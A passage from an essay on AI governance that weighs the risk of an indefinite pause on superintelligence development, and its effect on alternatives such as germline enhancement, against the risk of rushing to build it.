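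Inertia could also block the alternatives. Barnett lists bans on editing the human germline among those that may never end, and Yudkowsky and Soares's preferred plan would probably have to overturn them. TsviBT roughly estimates that 45% of the public supports germline changes to prevent disease and 30% supports them to raise intelligence. In *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?*, a commenter suggested that enhanced humans might come before dangerous AI if governments restricted both equally. But governments that had become very good at enforcing one ban might enforce both.

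The usual reply is that rushing is the more likely mistake today. One participant in a forum discussion about the length of a pause saw "way way more danger" in building superintelligence too fast than in never building it. They would argue for carefully relaxing a worldwide ban if it had stifled the field for decades, as with nuclear power. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at only 5% to 20%.

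The two mistakes also differ because a later generation can lift a pause, but nobody can undo a disastrous launch. Barnett replies that a pause might do lasting damage too, because enforcing it for long enough could require a global police state. He points to East Germany, where decades of communist rule still affected how people voted long after reunification. This is a good reason to avoid a pause that needs a police state, but a much weaker reason to avoid one that mainly requires inspecting data centres.

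A pause is more likely to break down than to last forever, but governments could still do harm by repeatedly postponing a decision and neglecting every alternative to scaling until the agreement collapsed. Any countries that then raced to build superintelligence would almost certainly do it by scaling.
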